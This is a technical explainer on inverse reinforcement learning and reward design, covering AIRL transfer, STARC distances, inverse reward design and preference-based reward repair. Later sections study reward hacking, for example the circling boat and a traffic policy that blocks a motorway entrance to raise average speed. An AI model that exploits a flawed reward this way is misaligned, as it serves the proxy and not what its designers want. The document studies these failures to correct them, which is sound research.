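A change in the discount factor has the same effect. Suppose an agent can go from a start to a finish either directly or through a middle state, and a new reward adds 90 points for entering the middle state and subtracts 100 for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the changes cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the expert's behaviour fits the new reward as well as the old one. With γ = 0.95, they add up to 90 − 95 = −5, so an agent using the new reward will avoid the middle state unless that route is at least 5 points better under the old one.

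These worst-case results prove that the demonstrations can't rule out a bad reward, but they don't prove that an algorithm will choose one. An algorithm that prefers simple rewards might never produce reward B. The discount example also needs large numbers to turn a small change in γ into a difference of 5 points. If rewards must stay within fixed limits, a small enough change in the environment can do only limited damage.

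### Why AIRL's theorem doesn't contradict this

These results don't contradict AIRL's theorem, which gives conditions for recovering a reward that works under all dynamics, because the two theorems allow different kinds of reward. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state. The AIRL theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the current state, and the learner searches only among rewards of that kind.

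Restricting the reward to depend only on the state excludes both rewards in the table, since they depend on the direction of each step. It also rules out redistribution, because a state-only reward does not depend on what happens next. When the dynamics are deterministic, decomposability, the condition that links states through shared predecessors, reduces any remaining shaping to a constant. A state-only reward for six states has six unknown numbers, and noisy behaviour determines 18 combinations.

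The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that the true reward is state-only. Demonstrations can sometimes refute this assumption, since six numbers usually can't reproduce the behaviour of someone who also cares about effort. But they can't confirm it, because for every state-only reward that fits, redistribution gives others that depend on the next state and fit equally well.

### Demonstrations from more than one environment

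Another way to narrow the set is to watch people with the same reward in different environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied this in 2021 for entropy-maximising experts whose reward depends on the state and the action but not on the next state. According to Skalse and Abate, the study showed that combining data from several environments reduces the ambiguity about the reward.

The junction from the AIRL section shows how this works. Going left from S leads to L and then to the goal, and going right leads to a dead end, R. Suppose that a person goes left 69 percent of the time. They may want to reach the goal, or they may simply like turning left. Let d be the extra reward for turning left and v the discounted value of being at L instead of R. In the maximum causal entropy model, with β = 1,

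d + v = log(69/31) ≈ 0.8.

If the two actions are swapped, so that left leads to the dead end, the log-odds of going left become d − v. If the person goes left only 31 percent of the time after the swap, d − v ≈ −0.8, which gives d = 0 and v = 0.8, so they care only about where they end up. If they go left half the time, d = v = 0.4, so they care equally about going left and about where they end up.

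The swap doesn't rule out the misleading reward from the AIRL section, with −9 at S, 10 at both L and R and 1 at the goal, because that reward is the same at L and R. Demonstrations with the added door from S straight to the goal would rule it out, because an expert with that reward would hardly ever use the door.

The general condition for two environments follows from the form of the ambiguity. Each environment i leaves possible every reward that differs from the true one by γEᵢ[kᵢ(s′)] − kᵢ(s), where kᵢ is any function of the state and Eᵢ is the average over next states in that environment. A wrong reward fits both environments if it can be written in both ways, that is, if for every state and action

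γE₁[k₁(s′)] − k₁(s) = γE₂[k₂(s′)] − k₂(s).

Setting k₁ and k₂ to the same constant always solves these equations and only adds a constant to the reward. If there are no other solutions, the two environments together identify the reward up to a constant. With n states there are 2n unknowns, so this requires 2n − 1 independent equations (a rank of 2n − 1). The swapped junction does not meet this condition, because setting both functions to −10 at L and R and 0 elsewhere is another solution.

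The condition applies only to rewards that don't depend on the next state. If a reward does depend on the next state, two environments determine its average under their own dynamics, but the average can still be different in a third.

### How different the environments must be

A rank condition is either met or not, which makes it a poor guide when demonstrations are limited. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that such conditions, which assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly, can't guarantee transfer when the learner has only demonstrations. They credit the condition for two experts to Rolland and colleagues (2022).

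When two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose each environment narrows the possible rewards to a line, and the true reward is where the two lines cross. Nearly identical environments give nearly parallel lines, and an error in the estimated behaviour shifts one of them. A shift of 0.01 moves the crossing point by 0.01 if the lines meet at a right angle, but by 0.01 / sin(1°), or about 0.57, if they meet at an angle of 1 degree.

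Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much environments differ using principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. They prove that a reward learned from at least two experts transfers to any dynamics if the experts' environments differ enough. For a reward learned from a single expert, they give a condition under which it transfers to slightly different dynamics. Their algorithm for learning from several experts has a guarantee that holds with high probability for a finite number of demonstrations.

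Collecting demonstrations in a suitably different environment may be impossible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner that has one environment, no further data and no grounds for restricting the reward. They describe three ways to choose among the rewards that fit:

- Pick any of them, which works only if the choice happens to be a good one.
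- Choose the policy that loses least under the least favourable reward, which can be too cautious and hard to compute.
- Choose the policy that does best on average over the rewards that fit.

They prefer the average, but the average depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Learners commonly treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, and Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any data. For example, if going right leads to a state with more options than going left, most randomly drawn rewards make going right optimal, because the best of many random numbers tends to be higher than the best of a few.

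Their weighting removes this bias. The learner can then plan with a single average reward, which they call the centroid, instead of computing a policy for every reward. This works because a policy's average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. They also derive a formula for the centroid. Planning with it is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it can still differ from the true reward. A better average only makes fuller use of the old data, while a second environment would provide new information about what the expert wants.

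### PPO, SAC and the dispute over AIRL

Several groups have found that rewards learned with AIRL transfer poorly in practice, and critics have blamed its decomposability condition or gaps in its proof. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) instead blames the reinforcement learning algorithm used with AIRL.

Zhang and colleagues compared two such algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy, so it learns from data the current policy has just collected. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy, so it also learns from data collected by earlier policies and needs less interaction with the environment. They tried each algorithm both for learning the reward with AIRL and for training a new policy in the new environment, which makes four combinations.

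One study repeated the two transfer tests from the AIRL paper, the maze with a moved opening and the ant with disabled legs, and added three more: two that moved to a maze with a more complicated layout and one that doubled the length of the ant's legs. In all five tests, learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked nearly as well as training with SAC on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Using PPO for both stages worked well in the original maze test but fell behind in the others.

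This design separates failures caused by the learned reward from failures in training the new policy. When SAC trains the new policy, the reward learned with PPO succeeds and the one learned with SAC fails, so the difference must come from the reward. When PPO trains the new policy on the reward learned with PPO, it does worse than SAC does on that same reward, so this difference comes from the second stage of training. Earlier studies that used SAC to learn the reward or PPO to train the new policy may therefore have underestimated AIRL. However, with five runs per method and only two families of task, the results are only weak evidence for a general rule.

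Zhang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their experiments. They argue that off-policy algorithms must reweight old data and that this makes learning noisier. If an old policy went left half the time and the current one goes left 90 percent of the time, each stored left turn gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each right turn gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The average weight is still 1, but the updates vary more, which could disturb the reward that AIRL learns alongside the policy. But standard SAC doesn't use these weights, because it draws fresh actions from the current policy when it updates its value estimates.

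*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from an overlapping group, recommended the same combination of PPO and SAC for a different reason. It argued that SAC's entropy bonus leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the expert's policy, and so on the original dynamics. Yangchun Zhang withdrew the paper on 27 October 2024, so the results above come from *On Reward Transferability*, which gives only the argument about noise. The withdrawn paper also found that AIRL imitated experts faster with SAC than with PPO on four tasks. If that is right, good imitation in the original environment is no evidence that the reward will transfer.

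### The random-matrix argument

Zhang and colleagues also propose a replacement for decomposability. Their condition for transfer is that P − I has rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix, and n is the number of states.

The withdrawn paper gives an example of why decomposability may not be enough. There are three states. From the middle one, the agent moves to each of the three with probability 1/3, and it never leaves either of the other two. All three states are linked, so the dynamics are decomposable, but P − I has rank 1, not 2. With γ close to 1, a potential of 3 on the last state and 0 on the others adds about (0 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 1 to the middle state's reward and almost nothing to the other two. The resulting reward still depends only on the state, but it differs from the true one by more than a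 constant. This can happen because the dynamics are random.

Nobody knows P in most real tasks, so Zhang and colleagues ask how often a random P would meet their condition. They draw each row at random from all sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and study the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. They prove that, with high probability, one singular value is exactly zero and the rest differ from 1 by at most an amount on the order of n^(−1/4), where n is the number of states. For the two sizes they simulated, 900 and 2,500 states, n^(−1/4) is about 0.18 and 0.14. They conclude that large environments nearly always meet the condition.

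Real environments are very different from these random matrices, in which the agent can jump from any state to any other in one step. A robot in a maze can reach only the neighbouring squares. On a ring of 900 squares where an agent steps left or right at random, P − I still has rank 899, but its smallest nonzero singular value is about 0.00002, so the condition barely holds. Zhang and colleagues allow for some barriers, and in their simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew.

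More fundamentally, the rank condition doesn't guarantee transfer. Suppose there are two states and every action moves the agent to the other one. P − I then has rank 1, as required, but all policies produce the same sequence of states, so every state-only reward fits the expert's behaviour. Decomposability correctly excludes this case, because the two states have no predecessor in common. The proof of the new condition goes wrong when it averages over the expert's actions, because information about the reward comes from comparing actions. The practical advice about PPO and SAC therefore rests on the experiments, and the random-matrix analysis adds little support.

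### Testing a learned reward

High scores in the training environment are weak evidence that a learned reward will transfer, because two rewards can agree completely there and still differ in other environments. A better test, used in the AIRL paper, is to change the dynamics and train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward alone. A policy that already does the task may keep doing it even if the reward gives little guidance. The new policy should be scored on the true reward, so this test is easiest in simulation, where the true reward is usually known.

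The score is easier to interpret alongside those of two other policies. One is trained on the true reward with the same algorithm and shows how much is achievable, and the other acts randomly and gives a lower reference point. Zhang and colleagues used both. Changing the environment in several ways also helps, since a reward that still works after a wall is moved may not work after the robot's body changes.

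When the true reward is known, researchers can also compare the two rewards directly, without training a policy. The obvious measure is the ordinary numerical distance, which squares the differences between the two sets of numbers, adds them up and takes the square root. It can be badly misleading. Suppose that an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and that someone has learned two candidate rewards:

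| | Left | Right | Numerical distance from true reward | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1 |

Candidate A leads to exactly the right behaviour even though it is numerically far from the true reward, while candidate B is numerically close but makes the agent choose the wrong action every time.

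The last column comes from one of the STARC metrics (short for standardised reward comparison), which Skalse and Abate describe. The calculation has three steps. The first removes the effects of shaping and redistribution, for example by picking any policy, computing its value function V and replacing the reward with

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)].

In the example, with a policy that chooses left and right equally often, the first step subtracts the average of the two rewards. The true reward becomes (0.05, −0.05), candidate A becomes (5, −5) and candidate B becomes (−0.05, 0.05). The second step divides each reward by its length to remove differences in scale. The true reward and A both become (0.71, −0.71), and B becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The third step takes half the distance between each candidate and the true reward, which is 0 for A and 1, the maximum, for B.

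STARC distances also bound how much an agent can lose by using the wrong reward. If the distance between the learned and true rewards is small, switching to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high loses at most a small part of the range between the best and worst possible true returns. At least one such switch loses a large part of that range if the distance is large. Skalse and Abate proved that any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

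Equivalent Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an older measure with the same purpose. It doesn't take the environment's dynamics into account. According to Skalse and Abate, it also limits the possible loss, but its guarantees are weaker than STARC's.

A STARC distance applies to only one set of dynamics and one discount factor. Rewards A and B from the earlier example have a distance of 0 on the slippery grid and 1 on the dry grid. A test of transfer therefore has to use the distance calculated with the new environment's dynamics.

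## A written reward as evidence: inverse reward design

Demonstrations from one environment don't fully determine what the person would want in another, and a hand-written reward has the same limitation. A designer picks the numbers with certain situations in mind and checks that the robot behaves well in them. In situations she never considered, the numbers may not reflect what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments she had in mind, and remain uncertain about what she wants in others.

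In the example from "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that must cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The reward favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought of, so its value under her reward is arbitrary. A robot that optimises the reward as written may drive straight through it. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's lava-free maps, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

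Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to the way people interpret language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. In inverse reward design (IRD), the robot similarly interprets the written reward by comparing its effects with those of other rewards the designer could have written.

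### The reward design problem

IRD builds on the reward design problem, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto formulated in 2010. It has four parts:

- the true reward
- a training environment, which is an MDP without a reward
- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write
- a model of the robot, which gives the probability of each trajectory under each proxy

The designer looks for the proxy that makes the robot earn the most true reward in the training environment. Singh et al. studied robots with limited abilities, which can do better with a proxy that differs from the true reward. In IRD, the designer is the one who has limited abilities and makes mistakes.

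The inverse problem is to infer the true reward from the proxy the designer chose. The robot knows the training environment, the other proxies she could have written, and the model of the robot. It also has a prior, meaning a probability for each candidate true reward before it considers the proxy.

To solve the problem, the robot needs a behavioural model for someone writing a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

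P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β · E[R(τ)]) / Z.

R(τ) is the true reward of a trajectory, and E is the average over the trajectories the robot would produce by following the proxy in the training environment. The exponent therefore increases with how good the resulting behaviour is under the true reward. β represents the designer's skill. With β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and with a very large β she almost always picks one of the best. Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of exp(β · E[R(τ)]) over every proxy she could have written. The robot multiplies this probability by the prior and rescales to get the posterior, its updated probability for each candidate.

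Suppose that the training map offers two routes to the target, a path of six dirt cells and a shortcut of two dirt cells and two grass cells. Each dirt cell has a weight of −1, and Alice can set the weight of a grass cell to −1, −3 or −5. She chooses −3. Assume that the robot plans perfectly and that β = 1. The robot takes the shortcut if the grass weight is −1 and the dirt path if it is −3 or −5.

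If the true weight is −1, the dirt path is worth −6 and the shortcut −4. One of the three proxies leads to the shortcut and two lead to the dirt path, so the probability that Alice writes −3 is

exp(−6) / (exp(−4) + 2 · exp(−6)) ≈ 0.11.

The other rows follow in the same way, with equal prior probabilities for the three weights:

| True weight of grass | Dirt path | Shortcut | Probability of writing −3 | Posterior |
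|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | −4 | 0.11 | 10% |
| −3 | −6 | −8 | 0.47 | 44% |
| −5 | −6 | −12 | 0.50 | 46% |

A literal robot would take −3 as certain. The IRD robot mostly rules out −1 but barely distinguishes −3 from −5, since both lead to the dirt path. It finds −5 slightly more likely than −3, the number Alice wrote, because if grass were that bad, the shortcut would be a worse mistake, and she would have been less likely to write a proxy that leads the robot to take it.

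No route on this map contains lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in every return. The probabilities in the table are therefore the same whatever the true lava weight is, and the robot keeps its prior over the lava weight even if Alice wrote a number for it.

### Two ways to approximate Z

Z had only three terms in this example. With realistic features there are infinitely many possible proxies, and for each one the robot must solve a planning problem to find out what it would do. Z also depends on the true reward, so it doesn't cancel when the robot compares candidates. (The plans themselves can be reused, because the robot's behaviour under a proxy doesn't depend on which candidate is true.)

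Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans for each and adds up the results. Including the candidate true reward itself among the proxies helped. The printed formula leaves out the exponential in the candidate's term, probably by mistake. In the grass example, it would add −6 instead of exp(−6), which could make Z negative.

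The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, as in the maximum entropy model. If the robot would follow a single trajectory τ₀ under the proxy, the posterior becomes

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(true reward) · [exp(R(τ₀)) / Σ exp(R(τ))]^β.

The part in brackets is the maximum entropy probability of one demonstration of τ₀. Raising it to the power β gives the probability of β independent demonstrations that all follow τ₀. The robot therefore computes what it would do in the training environment under Alice's proxy, treats this as β demonstrations from her, and runs ordinary IRL. A larger β means the robot assumes Alice is better at writing rewards, so it counts her proxy as more demonstrations.

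In the grass example, one imagined demonstration of the dirt path gives posteriors of 6, 44 and 50 percent, close to the exact ones. With β = 2, they become 1, 43 and 56 percent.

This approximation also shows the main similarity between IRD and IRL, which is that both use behaviour in the training environment as evidence. Both therefore leave the same kind of ambiguity about other environments. But a written reward can replace many demonstrations with one short formula.

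### Planning with an uncertain reward

The posterior is useful only if the robot accounts for the uncertainty when it plans. Maximising expected reward doesn't do this, because it amounts to planning with the average reward, as in Lazzati and Metelli's centroid method.

Suppose that the robot's prior gives lava an equal chance of being worth +4, −1 or −3 points per cell. A new map has a short route with two dirt cells and two lava cells, and a detour with six dirt cells:

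| Lava weight | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 6 | −6 |
| −1 | −4 | −6 |
| −3 | −8 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | −8 | −6 |

A robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava, because that route has an expected reward of −2 and the detour has −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of reward functions from the posterior and have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. The robot then takes the detour, because the short route could lose 8 points.

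The rule avoids lava only because lava is unfamiliar. If the two lava cells were replaced with gold that is actually worth 4 points per cell, a robot with the same prior for gold would still take the detour, because gold didn't appear in training either. It would score −6 instead of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using the example of a giant pot of gold.

A less extreme rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this rule to a reward learned from demonstrations on a grid. The learner knows the reward of every tile except one, which is on the quickest route to the goal. That tile's reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. With the average reward, the agent crosses the tile because the estimated value of crossing is 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going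 around. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the agent goes around.

In the lava example, the short route's reward has a standard deviation of about 5.9 points. The robot takes the detour if it subtracts more than about 0.7 standard deviations, and otherwise takes the short route. Someone has to choose that multiple, and a training map without lava doesn't help with the choice.

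The worst case can be taken over a whole route or at each step separately. For example, a route might cross one cell of lava and one of ice, with two sampled reward functions. One gives lava −3 and ice +2, and the other gives lava +2 and ice −3. The whole route totals −1 under either function, so its worst case is −1. Taken step by step, the worst case is −6, because each cell gets the lower of its two rewards, which is −3.

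Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They think this is because the robot uses a limited number of sampled rewards. In the step-by-step version, the robot avoids lava if even one sample gives lava a low value, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample in which every unfamiliar terrain is bad.

### The choice of reference point

Worst-case planning has another complication, which is that rewards have no natural zero. Subtracting the reward of some fixed reference route from every option never changes which has the highest average. But the amount subtracted is different under each candidate reward, so it can change which option has the best worst case. The lava example shows this:

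| Reference | Short route, worst case | Detour, worst case | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cells at all | −8 | −6 | Detour |
| The short route | 0 | −12 | Short route |
| The detour | −2 | 0 | Detour |

When the short route is the reference, it scores 0 under every candidate reward, while the detour scores −12 if lava is worth +4, so the cautious choice is now to drive through the lava. In general, the cautious choice between two options is the reference unless the other is better under every sampled reward.

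Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. The first is the robot's initial state, which makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. The second is the average mix of terrain the robot would meet in training under the proxy. In the example this mix is six dirt cells, the same as the detour. A robot that uses this reference falls back on familiar behaviour. The third is the logarithm of the maximum entropy normalising constant, which roughly measures how much reward the new map offers overall.

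The training mix worked best as the reference. The paper attributes this to the similarity between its training and test maps, which usually lets the robot find a route like the ones it knows, and suggests that the best reference will depend on the situation. If every route were unfamiliar, the robot would not have that option.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. For each method, they measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

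In the two simplest versions, the robot's sensors label each terrain. In the side-effect version, described above, the robot has a feature for lava, but training gives no information about that feature's weight.

The reward-hacking version has two sensors that each report grass, dirt or target. They always agree in training. On the test map, the first sensor reports lava as grass and the second reports it as a target. If a target is worth 10 points, a designer could attach all 10 to the first sensor, all 10 to the second, or 5 to each, and the robot would behave the same way in training. A lava cell would then get 0, 10 or 5 points from the target reading, so its worst case is 0. A real target gets 10 under all three rewards, so the cautious robot goes there.

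In two harder versions, the robot sees no terrain labels, only 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on the hidden terrain. Alice wants to give a target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and she forgets lava. In the raw-observation version, she collects 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fits a linear function from the 50 numbers to these rewards. In the classifier version, she trains a classifier to recognise the three terrains and assigns each predicted terrain its reward.

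The IRD robot entered lava less often than the literal robot in both simple versions. It did about as well with raw observations, even though it had no feature for lava. Many linear functions of the 50 numbers fit Alice's reward on familiar terrain, and some of them give lava a low value, which is enough to make a cautious robot avoid it.

Classifier features made the task much harder for every method. The classifier has no lava category, so it must label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. If each lava cell had a one in three chance of being labelled a target, a map with five of them would contain at least one false target 87 percent of the time. Inference is also harder for IRD because it receives only the classifier's output. It has to find weights that reproduce the training behaviour and, at the same time, estimate how uncertain those weights are. With raw observations, finding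 the weights is easy because the proxy is already a linear function of the features.

The results show that the inference and the cautious planner work together as intended, but the test favours caution. Only entering lava counts as a failure, so a robot that avoided lava but never reached the target would get a perfect score. The maps also had nothing like gold, so avoiding everything unfamiliar was always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose the planning rule and the reference point after a preliminary comparison that used the same side-effect and reward-hacking features.

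### Assumptions about the reward and the designer

The method can find the true reward only if that reward is among the candidates, and in these experiments all the candidates are linear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would come close to the true reward. The inference also requires solving planning problems explicitly, which is too slow for complex environments.

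The model of the designer is simple too. It treats her errors as random and independent, whereas a real designer might, for example, underestimate every penalty. No people took part in the experiments, which used proxies chosen at random or fixed in advance.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object that the designer may misunderstand the environment, and there may then be no single true reward to infer. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the designer mixes up the two. They argue that any reward she would accept as correct makes the robot press the wrong switch.

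This is true if the reward is for pressing a switch. If the reward is for being in the safe state, the robot will press a different switch from the one she expects but still end up where she wanted. AIRL relies on this advantage of state-only rewards when the actions are swapped. The example is therefore weaker than Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest, though IRD does need a model of the environment as the designer imagined it. If she imagined it wrongly and the robot doesn't know that, the robot will misread her choice of proxy.

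Their own method starts from the designer's picture of the environment. It assumes that every optimal route in that pictured environment passes through all the states she wants the robot to visit and none of the states she wants it to avoid. This gives a list of possible goals and a list of possible dangers. If the robot can't satisfy both lists in the real environment, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict. On small grids of up to 144 cells, the average number of questions ranged from about 1 to 14.

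Mechergui and Sreedharan also report that IRD violated an average of 0.9 to 6 of the designer's expectations per problem. However, they left out the posterior and gave the planner a fixed reward, positive for the possible goals and negative for the possible dangers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about IRD, whose main feature is its uncertainty about the reward.

### Asking the designer

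Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would use the posterior to ask the designer further questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues developed a way to choose those questions.

Their example is an assistant that buys flights. Alice would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She first writes a reward that counts only the price, and the assistant picks a 6-dollar flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for layovers, the assistant picks the 7-dollar nonstop flight she wanted, so she stops revising the reward. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one because it is cheaper.

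The final reward shows only that the 7-dollar flight was the best in training. To learn more, the assistant asks Alice to choose between two rewards that ignore layovers. With the first, it would buy the 6-dollar overnight flight, and with the second, an 8-dollar daytime flight. Alice wants neither flight, but she chooses the second reward. If the two flights are otherwise alike, this shows that she would pay 2 dollars more to fly by day.

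Choosing the best of five rewards has 5 possible outcomes, while comparisons between pairs can reveal a complete ranking, which has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. Mindermann and colleagues choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H is entropy, and E is the average over the current posterior. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely. If Alice would certainly choose A under one and B under the other, her answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy would be 0 if the assistant knew the true reward, so the question gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information about the reward. If she would toss a coin under both rewards, her answer also has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the true reward would not reduce it, so the question gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

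The program can also ask Alice to set the weights of one or a few features, for example with sliders, while the others stay fixed. The inference uses only the behaviour that a reward produces, so she can answer questions about simple rewards while the program infers a more complicated one. In the experiments, questions about linear rewards were enough to infer a true reward that also contained products of features.

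Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on a flight-buying task with 20 features per flight, and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects for the robot to approach or avoid. They measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best behaviour, in 100 new environments. Small questions with randomly chosen options led to lower regret than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers, and choosing the options by information gain improved the results further. The simulated designers followed the same behavioural model that the inference assumed, with the same β, so real people's answers would probably give worse results.

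Mindermann and colleagues say their method can't infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. Every reward Alice compares would produce a route without lava, so her answers provide no information about lava's weight. In their experiments, they also plan with the average reward, which doesn't make the plans cautious about unfamiliar terrain. An online project proposal, *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, suggests combining the method with cautious planning and updating the posterior as batches of test data arrive.

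*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies the same idea to demonstrations. In its example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances, either because the distance doesn't matter or because it is too much to think about. The paper models this with a separate β for each feature. β and the feature's reward weight appear only as a product, so if β is close to zero, any weight fits the demonstrations about equally well.

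The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, using simulations to judge how much variation to expect. It then states which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account. In a simulation and a user study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random ones. But it can't use variation to find a feature that never appears in the demonstrations, since that feature's value is zero every time.

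### A separate reward for each environment

If Alice did think of lava, she could add a map with lava to the training set. Her reward would then have to work on every map at once, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour on one map often spoils it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combine them with IRD. They assume that, given the true reward, each proxy depends only on its own environment, so the probabilities multiply:

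P(true reward | all proxies) ∝ P(true reward) · P(proxy 1 | true reward) · P(proxy 2 | true reward) · …

Take the training map from before, on which Alice gave grass a weight of −3 and the robot took the path of six dirt cells. Suppose that a second map has the same shortcut but a dirt path of ten cells. There she writes −1, and the robot takes the shortcut. With one imagined demonstration per map, the results are:

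| True weight of grass | Probability of dirt path, map 1 | Probability of shortcut, map 2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 11.7% |
| −3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 76.5% |
| −5 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 11.7% |

The two proxies have different values, but the behaviour they produce is consistent, and together they point to −3. The first map alone couldn't distinguish −3 from −5. As with demonstrations from several environments, the second map helps because it involves a different trade-off between grass and distance.

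Unlike the original IRD experiments, this study had human participants. Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 for a grid task and 60 for planning the movements of a simulated robot arm near a person and a vase. Participants adjusted the reward weights with sliders until the robot followed a trajectory shown on the screen. On average, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4 percent less time than designing one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Participants also rated designing separate rewards as easier.

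Part of this improvement could have come from the IRD inference rather than from the separate rewards. To test this, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single reward. That reduced its regret in the grid task, but the separate rewards still did significantly better in both tasks.

In further experiments on grids with five terrains, the advantage of separate design was clearest when each map contained three or four of the terrains. With only two, the trade-off was easy with either method, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

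Participants could see the trajectory they were supposed to produce, so the study tested whether they could translate known behaviour into numbers. A designer at work must also decide what the robot should do and which environments to include, and forgetting lava is a mistake in those decisions.

### Repairing a reward that fails in training

IRD assumes that the proxy leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. The boat race doesn't fit this assumption, because the boat went in circles on the same course for which the designers had chosen the score. A robot using IRD would therefore treat the circling as evidence of what the designers wanted.

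Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

The correction g is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and shows a person pairs of trajectories, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, such as a policy trained to imitate a few human demonstrations. The person picks the better trajectory in each pair, and the method adjusts g to fit these choices.

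Suppose the proxy gives a circling boat 20 points and a finishing boat 15, but the person prefers the boat that finishes. Either lowering the first score or raising the second could correct the ranking. PBRR is biased toward lowering the score of the worse trajectory, on the grounds that most reward hacking exploits rewards that are too high. It is also biased against changing the proxy where it already ranks a pair correctly. Both biases weaken over time so that the method can still correct other kinds of error.

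Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks whose proxies have known faults. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards the average speed of the cars, and the trained policy blocks a motorway entrance so that slower traffic can't join. In the pandemic task, the proxy omits the political damage lockdowns cause, and the policy keeps strict rules in place when few people are infected. The other two tasks were watering tomatoes and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes.

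After two rounds of corrections, PBRR had a clearly higher true reward than every alternative on three of the tasks and matched the best alternative on the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from comparisons alone and other ways of correcting the proxy, but not IRD. PBRR also ended up better than the reference policy on all four tasks. Each result is an average of three runs, and a program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error.

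The repaired rewards were also good enough to train new policies from scratch. With longer training, the traffic and pandemic policies performed as well as before or better. Performance on the insulin task eventually got worse, so the repaired reward still contained errors that a policy could exploit with more training.

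## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

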